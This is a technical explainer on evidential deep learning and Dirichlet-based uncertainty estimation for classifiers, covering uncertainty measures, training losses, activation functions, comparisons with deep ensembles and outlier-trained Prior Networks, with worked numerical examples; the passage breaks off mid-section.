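# Evidential deep learning and Dirichlet-based uncertainty: how the method works and where it fails

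## What a Dirichlet output says about a classifier's uncertainty

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's classifications are. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class. An evidential network outputs a distribution over such sets of probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, and a wider distribution is meant to indicate that the training data are less relevant to the input. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the name and a version that learns from class labels alone. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) proposed a closely related network. Evidential networks are attractive largely because they need only one set of weights and one pass through them, whereas the usual way to get similar information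 is to train several networks and look at where they disagree.

### Why one probability vector is not enough

A neural classifier with K classes ends in K real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In their survey *Prior and Posterior Networks*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) show what class probabilities leave out, using an example with two overlapping clusters of points, one per class. A classifier gives some new point a probability of one half for each class. The point may lie where the clusters overlap, in which case one half each is the right answer and thousands more examples would not change it. But it may also lie far from both clusters, where the training data don't support any answer. The output is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which one applies.

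The standard names for the two situations are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or class overlap in the data, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and should shrink as relevant data accumulate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the second. They add that the boundary between the two types depends on how the problem is set up. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added, so a new measurement can remove uncertainty that more examples could not.

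The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters whenever a system can do something other than answer, because labelling more examples helps reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A softmax output can also be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, because nothing forces it to be flat there. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1, a standard network assigned high probability to 2 at around 60 to 100 degrees and to 5 at around 110 to 130 degrees.

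### The simplex and the Dirichlet density

With three classes, every possible probability vector is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty in one class and the centre for (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The general version of this triangle is the probability simplex, the set of all vectors of K non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A softmax classifier picks one point of the simplex for each input. A Dirichlet network spreads a density over all of it:

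$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad B(\alpha) = \frac{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(S)}, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

The K positive numbers $\alpha_k$ are the concentration parameters, and their sum S is the total concentration. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to the real numbers; $B(\alpha)$ is there only to make the density integrate to 1. The mean and variance of each class probability are

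$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1}$$

The mean of the Dirichlet distribution is the network's ordinary prediction. It depends only on the ratios between the concentration parameters, so multiplying them all by ten makes the distribution much narrower without changing the prediction.

Malinin and Gales use this to show that ordinary training of a softmax classifier does not determine S. If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the softmax output is exactly the mean of the Dirichlet. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every $\alpha_k$ by the same factor. This changes S but not the softmax output or the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. A Dirichlet network therefore needs a different loss for the width of its Dirichlet to be meaningful.

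A die gives the clearest example of what the width could mean. *A Survey on Dirichlet Neural Networks*, a blog review, works through estimating its face probabilities. Before any roll, the observer has a prior, which is a Dirichlet with some starting parameters. After $N_k$ rolls that show face k, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet in which $\alpha_k$ becomes $\alpha_k + N_k$. Starting from Dir(1, 1, 1), which is flat over the triangle, 27 observations spread evenly over three outcomes lead to Dir(10, 10, 10). If all 27 had been the first outcome, the result would be Dir(28, 1, 1).

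The count interpretation is exact for a die but only an analogy for a classifier. Most images occur once in a training set, and a new image has never occurred, so it has no label counts. The network has to produce count-like numbers from whatever the new input shares with the old ones. Researchers disagree about whether the learned numbers should be read as counts.

### Measuring the uncertainty

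The simplest score is vacuity, K/S, which comes from older work on belief. Dempster–Shafer theory generalises Bayesian probability by allowing belief to be assigned to a set of possibilities. Belief assigned to the set of all classes represents not knowing which class is correct. Subjective logic connects these beliefs to the Dirichlet. If class k has evidence $e_k \ge 0$ and $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, it receives belief $e_k/S$, and the share left over across all classes is K/S. Evidential deep learning adopted the term "evidence", the added 1 and this leftover share.

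In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, a belief of 0.8 in the first class leaves a vacuity of 0.2. Then S = 10/0.2 = 50, the evidence for the first class is 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the Dirichlet has parameters 41, 1, …, 1. With no evidence, S = K and vacuity is 1.

Vacuity ignores where on the simplex the density sits. A second group of measures starts from Shannon entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes have equal probability. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The entropy of the mean splits into two terms:

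$$H(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I(y, p)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty of the prediction. The expected entropy $\mathbb{E}[H(p)]$ is the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet, and it estimates the aleatoric part. The remainder $I(y, p)$ is the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities: how much, on average, seeing the label would reveal about the right probability vector. It is large when the drawn vectors differ and zero when they coincide, and it serves as the epistemic part. For the Dirichlet neither term needs sampling, since

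$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)] = \psi(S+1) - \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\, \psi(\alpha_k + 1)$$

where ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of ln Γ. Subtracting this from the entropy of the mean gives the mutual information.

Differential entropy measures the spread of the density itself:

$$H[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)] = \ln B(\alpha) + (S - K)\,\psi(S) - \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1)\,\psi(\alpha_k)$$

Differential entropy is highest for the flat Dirichlet. Unlike the entropy of a probability vector, it can be negative, so only comparisons between values matter.

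Two cases with K = 3 show how the measures relate. When the parameters are whole numbers, the difference between two digamma values is a sum of fractions. For Dir(1, 1, 1), the expected entropy is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.833 nats. The entropy of the mean is ln 3, or 1.099, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, is 0.265. For Dir(10, 10, 10), the entropy of the mean is the same, but the expected entropy is ψ(31) − ψ(11) = 1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/30, or 1.066, so the mutual information is only 0.033.

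| | Dir(1, 1, 1) | Dir(10, 10, 10) | Dir(28, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) |
| Standard deviation of the first probability | 0.236 | 0.085 | 0.045 |
| Vacuity | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy of the mean | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.291 |
| Expected entropy | 0.833 | 1.066 | 0.263 |
| Mutual information | 0.265 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Differential entropy | −0.69 | −2.27 | −4.80 |

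Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(10, 10, 10) are the two readings of the ambiguous softmax output. They have the same mean, but Dir(1, 1, 1) has ten times the vacuity and about eight times the mutual information. Ideally, a classifier would output Dir(10, 10, 10) for an input in a region where classes overlap and Dir(1, 1, 1) for an input unlike anything in training. Dir(28, 1, 1) confidently predicts the first class, but it has the same vacuity as Dir(10, 10, 10) because both rest on 27 units of evidence. Judging whether a prediction is likely to be right therefore requires the mean as well as the vacuity.

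Mutual information is also nearly the same for the two Dirichlets with S = 30, because when the concentration parameters are large it is close to (K − 1)/(2(S + 1)), here 0.032, whatever the mean. Differential entropy depends on the mean, and falls from −2.27 to −4.80 as the density moves into a corner.

Splitting the variance shows the role of S even more clearly. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a class-by-class decomposition instead of the entropy one. The total variance of the yes-or-no outcome "class k" is $\hat p_k(1 - \hat p_k)$, and the epistemic part is the variance of $p_k$. For a Dirichlet, the formula above gives an epistemic share of exactly 1/(S + 1), which is 1/4 for Dir(1, 1, 1) and 1/31 for the other two.

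Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) proved in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information does not peak at the flat distribution, even though that distribution represents knowing nothing. Within the Dirichlet family, it keeps rising as the concentration parameters drop below 1 and the density concentrates in the corners. For example, Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a mutual information of 0.844 nats, more than three times the flat value. Such a distribution describes someone who is sure that the answer is clear-cut but has no idea which class it is. Adding 1 to non-negative evidence rules these cases out, while setting $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$ allows them.

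A flat Dirichlet is compatible with any level of noise in the data, from none to the maximum, so the expected entropy of 0.833 for Dir(1, 1, 1) is not evidence of considerable noise. Researchers also disagree about how well any of these quantities track the uncertainty that more data would resolve. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of it.

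### Deep ensembles and their price

Deep ensembles are the established alternative and need no Dirichlet. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains M networks separately on the same task (M = 5 by default) and averages their probabilities. Each network starts from its own random weights and sees the full training set in its own random order. Giving each network a different resample of the data made results worse.

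For one input, the ensemble yields M points on the simplex where a Dirichlet network yields a density. The entropy split carries over, with averages over members in place of averages over the Dirichlet:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average prediction and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The last term is the disagreement among the members, the ensemble's counterpart of mutual information. If three networks each output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the average is uniform and the disagreement is zero. If each network instead assigns 0.9 to a different class and 0.05 to each of the other two, the average is still uniform, but the disagreement is 0.70 nats.

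Ensembles also improve the predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Most of the gain came from the first five networks. Any single-network method therefore competes with ensembles on accuracy as well as on uncertainty scores.

An ensemble of M networks requires M training runs, M times as many parameters to store and M passes for every prediction. The training runs can happen in parallel, which saves time but not computation. Wimmer and colleagues note that the computation needed for training usually limits ensembles to between five and ten members, a small sample for estimating a spread. A Dirichlet network is meant to give the whole density from K numbers in a single pass, provided that training can make the density wide for the right inputs.

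### How researchers test the scores

Datasets don't label each image with the correct epistemic uncertainty, so researchers judge uncertainty scores by how useful they are. The most common test is out-of-distribution detection. Researchers train a network on one dataset, such as handwritten digits, then test it on a mix of new digits and out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source, such as images of letters. A good uncertainty score is higher for the letters than for the digits.

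AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the result. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a letter, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so vacuity and −S have the same AUROC, and it stays the same even if a network's vacuity is a hundred times too small everywhere.

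The choice of uncertainty measure can decide whether a Dirichlet network detects unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales trained one on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested how well its scores separated new digits from characters of many alphabets. When they added strong random noise to the inputs in both training and testing, differential entropy still reached an AUROC of 99.8%. Mutual information from the same network fell to 22.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually ranked the noisy digits as more unfamiliar than the characters. Their training pushes the output on unfamiliar inputs towards the flat Dirichlet, where every α = 1. Differential entropy is at its maximum there, but mutual information can rise further when α falls below 1, which may explain the difference.

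Selective classification tests whether an uncertainty score helps a system decide when not to answer. The system abstains on the cases it scores as most uncertain, and the tester measures accuracy on the rest. If the score is useful, accuracy rises as the system abstains more often. Errors caused by class overlap count as much as errors caused by unfamiliar inputs, which favours measures of total uncertainty. When Malinin and Gales used their scores to detect misclassified images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the largest class probability gave an AUROC of 92.2% and differential entropy gave 90.9%.

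Calibration asks whether the probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the cases to which a classifier gives a probability of 0.3, about 30% should turn out to belong to the class. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made their main measure. One sorts N predictions into bins $B_1, B_2, \dots$ by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

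$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a bin holds 200 of 1,000 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.9, and 160 of them are right, it adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the calibration error. A classifier that always outputs the overall class frequencies would have a calibration error close to zero, so a low value does not make a classifier useful. A classifier can also be well calibrated without a Dirichlet output. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some families of image classifiers combine high accuracy with good calibration. For an evidential network, the calculation uses only the Dirichlet's mean, so multiplying every concentration parameter by ten would cut vacuity to a tenth without changing the calibration error.

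## Learning Dirichlet parameters from class labels

An ordinary classifier's training set labels each input with its correct class but contains no target for the total concentration S. A network trained only on class labels therefore has to learn S indirectly, through the way the loss depends on it. The Sensoy method does this in a few steps, and much later work changes only one or two of them.

### From logits to evidence

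The Sensoy method replaces the softmax layer and keeps the rest of the network unchanged. For each input, the network computes K logits, and a non-negative activation function g turns each logit into evidence, $e_k = g(z_k)$. Adding 1 to each evidence value gives the concentration parameters, which determine the prediction and the vacuity as before.

Sensoy and colleagues used the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits 4, 1 and −2. The evidence is then (4, 1, 0) and the concentration parameters are (5, 2, 1), with S = 8. The predicted class probabilities are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the vacuity is 3/8, or 0.375.

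A softmax layer would give class 1 a probability of 0.95 from the same logits. The evidential prediction is more cautious partly because the added 1s act like one imaginary observation of each class. These three imaginary observations affect the prediction substantially when there are only five units of evidence, but would hardly change it if there were 500.

### Three losses

Let t be the true class, and let $y_k$ be 1 for k = t and 0 otherwise. Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. Two of them take a familiar loss for a probability vector p and average it over the Dirichlet. For the squared error this gives

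$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2\Big] = \sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1}$$

and for the cross-entropy it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p_t] = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_t)$$

The remaining loss averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. It is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability that the whole Dirichlet assigns to the observed label:

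$$-\ln \mathbb{E}[p_t] = \ln S - \ln \alpha_t$$

If class 1 is the true class in the example, the expected squared error is 0.219 + 0.059 = 0.278. The expected cross-entropy is 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7, or 0.510, and the marginal-likelihood loss is ln(8/5), or 0.470.

All three losses fall when the true class gains evidence. The squared error also has a variance part, 0.059 in this example, which falls whenever the Dirichlet narrows. Multiplying all three concentration parameters by ten would leave the prediction unchanged but reduce the variance part to 0.007. Sensoy and colleagues proved that the variance part is smaller than the error part for each class, and they took this to mean that training prioritizes fitting the label over narrowing the distribution.

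The marginal-likelihood loss depends only on the Dirichlet's mean, not its variance, but it still drives evidence upwards because 1 is added to each class's evidence. When the wrong classes have no evidence, the true class has a probability of $(e_t + 1)/(e_t + K)$, which approaches 1 only as $e_t$ grows without limit. So on any example that the network can fit, more evidence for the true class always lowers all three losses.

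Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because, in their experiments, the other two losses produced excessively high beliefs and made training less stable. They left explaining these results to future work, and later researchers have often chosen a different loss.

### The term that removes misleading evidence

A network can fit the labels and still assign evidence to wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a large circle in an image of a digit, which is good evidence for a 0 but also appears in some 6s. If such 6s are rare, reducing the evidence for 0 that the circle produces may raise the loss on the 0s more than it lowers the loss on the 6s. The network then keeps producing evidence for 0 whenever an image contains a large circle.

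Their remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat Dirichlet, which they compute after resetting the true class's concentration parameter to 1:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big), \qquad \tilde\alpha_k = y_k + (1 - y_k)\,\alpha_k$$

In the example $\tilde\alpha$ is (1, 2, 1), and the divergence is ln 3 − (1/2 + 1/3), or about 0.265. The full loss adds this divergence multiplied by the regulariser weight λ, which Sensoy and colleagues raised from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. At λ = 1 the total loss is 0.543. If class 2 were the true class instead, $\tilde\alpha$ would be (5, 1, 1), the divergence would be 1.241 and the squared-error loss would be 1.028. A network that can't classify such an example correctly can reduce the divergence by outputting less evidence, which raises the vacuity.

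The penalty also discourages increasing all the concentration parameters together. Multiplying those in the example by ten lowers the squared-error loss from 0.278 to 0.225 but raises the penalty from 0.265 to 2.83. However, the penalty calculation leaves out the true class's evidence, so it doesn't limit how large that evidence can grow. Evidence of (1000, 0, 0) has a penalty of exactly zero and a squared-error loss close to zero. Evidence can therefore become very large on examples that the network classifies easily, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret it as a count.

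### Belief matching

A method called belief matching does put a ceiling on the evidence. Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, start from Bayes' rule. Before seeing the label of an input, they assume a flat Dirichlet over its class probabilities. One label then adds 1 to the concentration parameter of the observed class, just as one roll of a die does. They train the network to approximate the resulting distribution by minimising a variational loss, which is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the label:

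$$\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_t) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big), \qquad \alpha_k = e^{z_k}$$

The first term is again the expected cross-entropy, but the divergence now covers the whole Dirichlet, including the true class. For the parameters (5, 2, 1), the divergence is 1.023, almost four times the Sensoy penalty. With λ = 1, the loss is 1.533, and reducing the evidence would lower it. The loss reaches its minimum of ln 3, or 1.099, at (2, 1, 1), which is the exact result of Bayes' rule after one observation.

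Such a network would have very low confidence in its predictions, since (2, 1, 1) gives the true class a probability of only one half. With 100 classes the probability would be 2/101. Joo and colleagues therefore used a small λ, which moves the optimum for the true class to 1 + 1/λ and leaves the wrong classes at 1. With λ = 0.01, the ideal output for a three-class training example is (101, 1, 1). Their ImageNet runs used λ values of 0.001 and 0.0001, which capped the true class's evidence at 1,000 and 10,000. The evidence no longer grows without limit, but its scale now depends directly on the researcher's choice of λ.

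Belief matching also does not add 1 to its concentration parameters, so they can fall below 1. The derivative of the digamma function exceeds 10,000 at 0.01, so small parameters can produce very large gradients. Joo and colleagues had difficulty training deep models, such as the 50-layer image classifier ResNet-50, without a reduced learning rate for the first five passes through the data and a cap on the size of the gradient.

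Joo and colleagues mainly report accuracy and calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 25.0% with softmax and 23.9% with belief matching. Expected calibration error fell from 13.48% to 4.25%, close to the 3.54% of an ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet, the error rate of a larger network fell from 20.7% to 20.2% in a single run. These measures use only the mean of the Dirichlet, as does the entropy score they plotted for unfamiliar images. The results therefore show that belief matching is a good regulariser for an ordinary classifier, but provide much less evidence about whether S carries useful information.

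### Activations and the zero-evidence region

Joo and colleagues left the Sensoy method out of their comparison, saying it did not scale to ResNet architectures. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, found a similar weakness. An evidential network with ReLU and squared-error loss reached only 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 points below a softmax network. They traced the problem to the ReLU activation.

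Training changes a logit in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and the chain rule makes the slope of the activation a factor in that gradient. For the marginal-likelihood loss it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \Big(\frac{1}{S} - \frac{y_k}{\alpha_k}\Big)\, g'(z_k)$$

If every logit for a training example is negative, ReLU gives zero evidence for every class, and its slope is zero at every logit. The gradient from that example is then zero, so its label has no effect on the network. Pandey and Yu call the set of such outputs the zero-evidence region.

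Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and the exponential function are also common activations. The table gives their slopes, and those of a later hybrid called the shifted exponential linear unit, at one negative and one positive logit.

| Activation | Evidence | Slope at z = −3 | Slope at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 1 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^z) | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| Exponential | e^z | 0.050 | 20.1 |
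| Shifted exponential linear unit | e^z if z ≤ 0, otherwise z + 1 | 0.050 | 1 |

Pandey and Yu proved that when all logits are negative, the exponential gives a larger update than softplus, and softplus a larger one than ReLU. The exponential's advantage over softplus is modest there, since its slope is 1 + e^z times as large, which is less than double for a negative logit. Both functions still give small gradients when the logits are very negative. With three classes and every logit at −3, the gradient on the true class's logit is −0.032 for the exponential and −0.030 for softplus, compared with −0.667 for an ordinary softmax classifier. As the logits fall further together, both evidential gradients approach zero, while the softmax gradient does not change.

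The exponential has a clearer advantage when a network is confidently wrong. Suppose a wrong class has 98 units of evidence and the other two classes have none, so S = 101. The gradient on the wrong logit is about 0.01 with ReLU or softplus, which is too small to correct the error quickly, and 0.97 with the exponential. This helps explain why networks that use ReLU or softplus rely so heavily on the KL term to remove wrong evidence.

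The KL term also has a drawback, because lowering the evidence for wrong classes moves an example closer to the zero-evidence region. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) showed how an example can get stuck there even without the KL term. They trained two small networks on four images of handwritten digits. The softmax network soon classified all four correctly. The evidential network, with ReLU and the squared-error loss, classified two correctly, but the other two ended up in the zero-evidence region and were still there after 100 iterations.

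The remedy in the 2023 paper is an extra loss term for correct evidence, $-\nu \ln e_t$, where ν is the vacuity and training treats it as a constant. With the exponential activation, the gradient of this term on the true class's logit is simply −ν. It is −1 when the network has no evidence at all and fades as evidence accumulates. The 2025 version uses the logit directly:

$$L_{\text{cor}} = \begin{cases} -\nu\, z_t & \text{if } z_t < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

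This form doesn't depend on which activation the network uses, and it switches off once the true class's logit is positive. Pandey and colleagues combined it with softplus, the exponential and the shifted exponential linear unit, which they designed to keep the exponential's slope for negative logits without letting evidence explode for positive ones. They reported these test accuracies, in per cent, averaged over three runs with the marginal-likelihood loss:

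| Dataset | ReLU | Softplus | Softplus + correct-evidence term | Exponential | Exponential + correct-evidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.10 | 98.20 | 98.61 | 98.83 | 98.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.50 | 95.15 | 95.28 | 95.24 | 95.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.50 | 75.61 | 76.09 | 75.76 | 76.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 33.08 | 90.25 | 90.63 | 90.01 | 90.63 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from replacing ReLU. The correct-evidence term adds between 0.1 and 0.6 points, and on CIFAR-100 its gain with the exponential activation is smaller than the spread between runs.

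The correct-evidence term matters much more when the KL weight is high. With a weight of 1 on CIFAR-100, the plain evidential network's accuracy fell to 34.3%, while the network with the term stayed at about 70%. But the network with the term was badly underconfident, with a calibration error of 26.4%. The plain network's calibration error was only 1.6% because its near-uniform predictions matched its poor accuracy. These accuracies also can't show whether a term that raises evidence on difficult training examples raises it on unfamiliar inputs too.

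Pandey and colleagues also compared the losses. On MNIST with the exponential activation, squared error gave consistently lower accuracy than the other two. They attribute this to the loss never exceeding 2, which limits the size of its gradients. Sensoy and colleagues had preferred squared error partly because it trained more stably, but they used ReLU and a small network.

### What later work removed

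Several parts of the Sensoy method have turned out to be optional, including the fixed 1 that it adds to the evidence for each class. Subjective logic allows any positive number c, so that $\alpha_k = e_k + c$ and the vacuity becomes cK/S, where cK is the prior weight. *R-EDL* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) shows what can go wrong when c is always 1. With 100 classes, a network that outputs 100 units of evidence for one class and none for any other gives that class a probability of only 101/200, or about one half. If c were 0.1, the probability would be 100.1/110, or 0.91.

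R-EDL tunes c on validation data. It keeps the KL term but drops the variance part of the squared-error loss, because the variance reaches zero only with infinite evidence. Chen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the uncertainty scores separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve, another ranking score for which 100% is perfect.

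| Version | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Detection of house numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensoy method | 83.55 | 79.12 |
| Variance part dropped, c = 1 | 88.53 | 83.24 |
| Variance part kept, c tuned | 90.03 | 84.04 |
| Both changes (R-EDL) | 90.09 | 85.00 |

Either change alone brings most of the gain, and the difference between the last two rows is within the variation between runs. Accuracy stayed close to 90% for values of c from 0.06 to 0.5, then fell to 88.5% at 1 and 86.4% at 1.5.

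Without the variance part, the squared error depends only on the mean, which stays the same when the evidence and c are multiplied by the same factor. A network that could rescale its evidence freely would therefore make the same predictions with any c. The benefit of changing c presumably comes from how easily training reaches the necessary evidence. With ten classes and no evidence for the wrong ones, a probability of 0.99 requires 890 units of evidence when c is 1, but only 89 when c is 0.1.

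The KL term is more contentious. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) also removed it in a follow-up, *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*. They object that the term suppresses evidence for wrong classes on every training example, although the stated aim was to do so on examples the network can't classify. A badly written 3 may look somewhat like an 8, in which case some evidence for 8 would be reasonable.

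On CIFAR-10, removing the KL term from the Sensoy method raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2% and the out-of-distribution detection score from 82.3% to 84.5%. It also raised the average evidence on out-of-distribution inputs from 29 to 471. With ten classes, 471 units of evidence give a vacuity of about 0.02, which would normally indicate near-certainty. Detection improved because evidence on familiar images also rose, to well over 1,000. Without the KL term, vacuity may still rank inputs usefully, but its value can no longer be read as the share of belief that the network assigns to no class.

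The expectation over the Dirichlet may also be unnecessary. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) replace it with a plug-in loss, which applies the ordinary squared error or cross-entropy to the Dirichlet's mean. The marginal-likelihood loss and the squared error in R-EDL are already plug-in losses. For smooth losses, they proved that the difference between the expected loss and its plug-in version shrinks in proportion to 1/(S + 1). Cross-entropy has a similar bound as long as the true class's probability isn't close to zero. In the running example, the expected cross-entropy is 0.510 and the plug-in version is 0.470. Making all the parameters ten times larger reduces the gap from 0.040 to 0.004.

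However, the approximation is poor when there is little evidence. For the flat Dirichlet with three classes, the two values are 1.5 and 1.099. The theorem therefore applies better to confident predictions than to the uncertain ones that evidential networks are supposed to identify.

An ordinary softmax classifier is a special case of this framework, with exponential evidence and c = 0. Hayta and colleagues compared it with evidential networks on recordings of 30 spoken commands. Each system abstained on the recordings it was most uncertain about until 99.9% of its remaining answers were correct. The table shows the share of all recordings that each system then answered correctly, averaged over five runs.

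| Network and loss | Abstaining by entropy of the mean (%) | Abstaining by vacuity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax, cross-entropy + KL term | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Softplus with c = 1, expected cross-entropy | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Softplus with c = 1, expected cross-entropy + KL term | 81.6 | 81.6 |

The plain softmax classifier with entropy did best, so the evidential output brought no advantage on this task. Vacuity became competitive when the loss included the KL term. This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 results, but Hayta and colleagues tried to predict which familiar recordings a network would get wrong, while Chen and colleagues tried to identify images from another source. The speech results also include an exception, as the softplus network with the plug-in cross-entropy reached 83.6% with either score, although its listed loss has no KL term. The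 differences between runs were large at this strict threshold, and the speech experiment used one dataset without unfamiliar inputs.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

None of these losses requires training a network from scratch. Joo and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet classification and trained only its last layer on other datasets. On photographs of cars, the error rate was 43.0% with softmax and 40.0% with belief matching. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) also converts pretrained models into evidential ones.

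Language models are a natural target for evidential methods because training an ensemble of them takes so much compute. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) fine-tunes one with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adaptation rank of 8, this leaves about 65,500 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The method also applies LoRA to the final classification layer. Its network learns by copying a teacher model's outputs, not from labels alone.

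Fine-tuning a language model directly on labels would make the problems of scale worse. If the classes were 50,000 possible next words and c were 1, 50,000 units of evidence for one word would give it a probability of only about one half. Limiting the classes to a handful of answer options, or lowering c, reduces the evidence needed. A large model can also fit a small labelled dataset almost perfectly, and the Sensoy loss then keeps falling as evidence for the true class grows. Belief matching's divergence over the whole Dirichlet would hold that evidence near 1/λ on the labelled examples, but it would not determine the evidence for other inputs.

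## Lowering the evidence away from the training data: outlier examples and density models

A loss computed only on labelled training examples constrains the network's output only at those examples. Elsewhere the output depends on how the network extrapolates, and nothing makes the evidence low there. In a ReLU network, once an input is scaled up far enough, every logit changes linearly with the scale. If a logit is rising, the evidence for its class can grow without limit, so the network becomes more certain as the input moves further from the training data.

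Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, demonstrate the gap by training several evidential networks on three clusters of points in a plane and mapping the epistemic uncertainty around them. Belief matching, which uses only the labelled points, couldn't distinguish the clusters from the empty space outside. It helped to train on outliers as well, or to estimate the density of the training data.

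### Sharp targets for familiar inputs, flat targets for outliers

In 2018, Malinin and Gales proposed Prior Networks, which also train on outliers, meaning inputs that belong to none of the classes. The outliers can come from another dataset or from a generative model that produces points just outside the region covered by the ordinary training data. Every training input then has a full Dirichlet distribution as its target, not just a label.

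Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, set the target for a familiar input to β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, where β is a number that the researcher chooses, such as 100. With three classes, an input of the first class has the target (101, 1, 1). Every outlier has the flat target (1, 1, 1). The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[D(\text{sharp target}, \text{output})\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[D(\text{flat target}, \text{output})\big]$$

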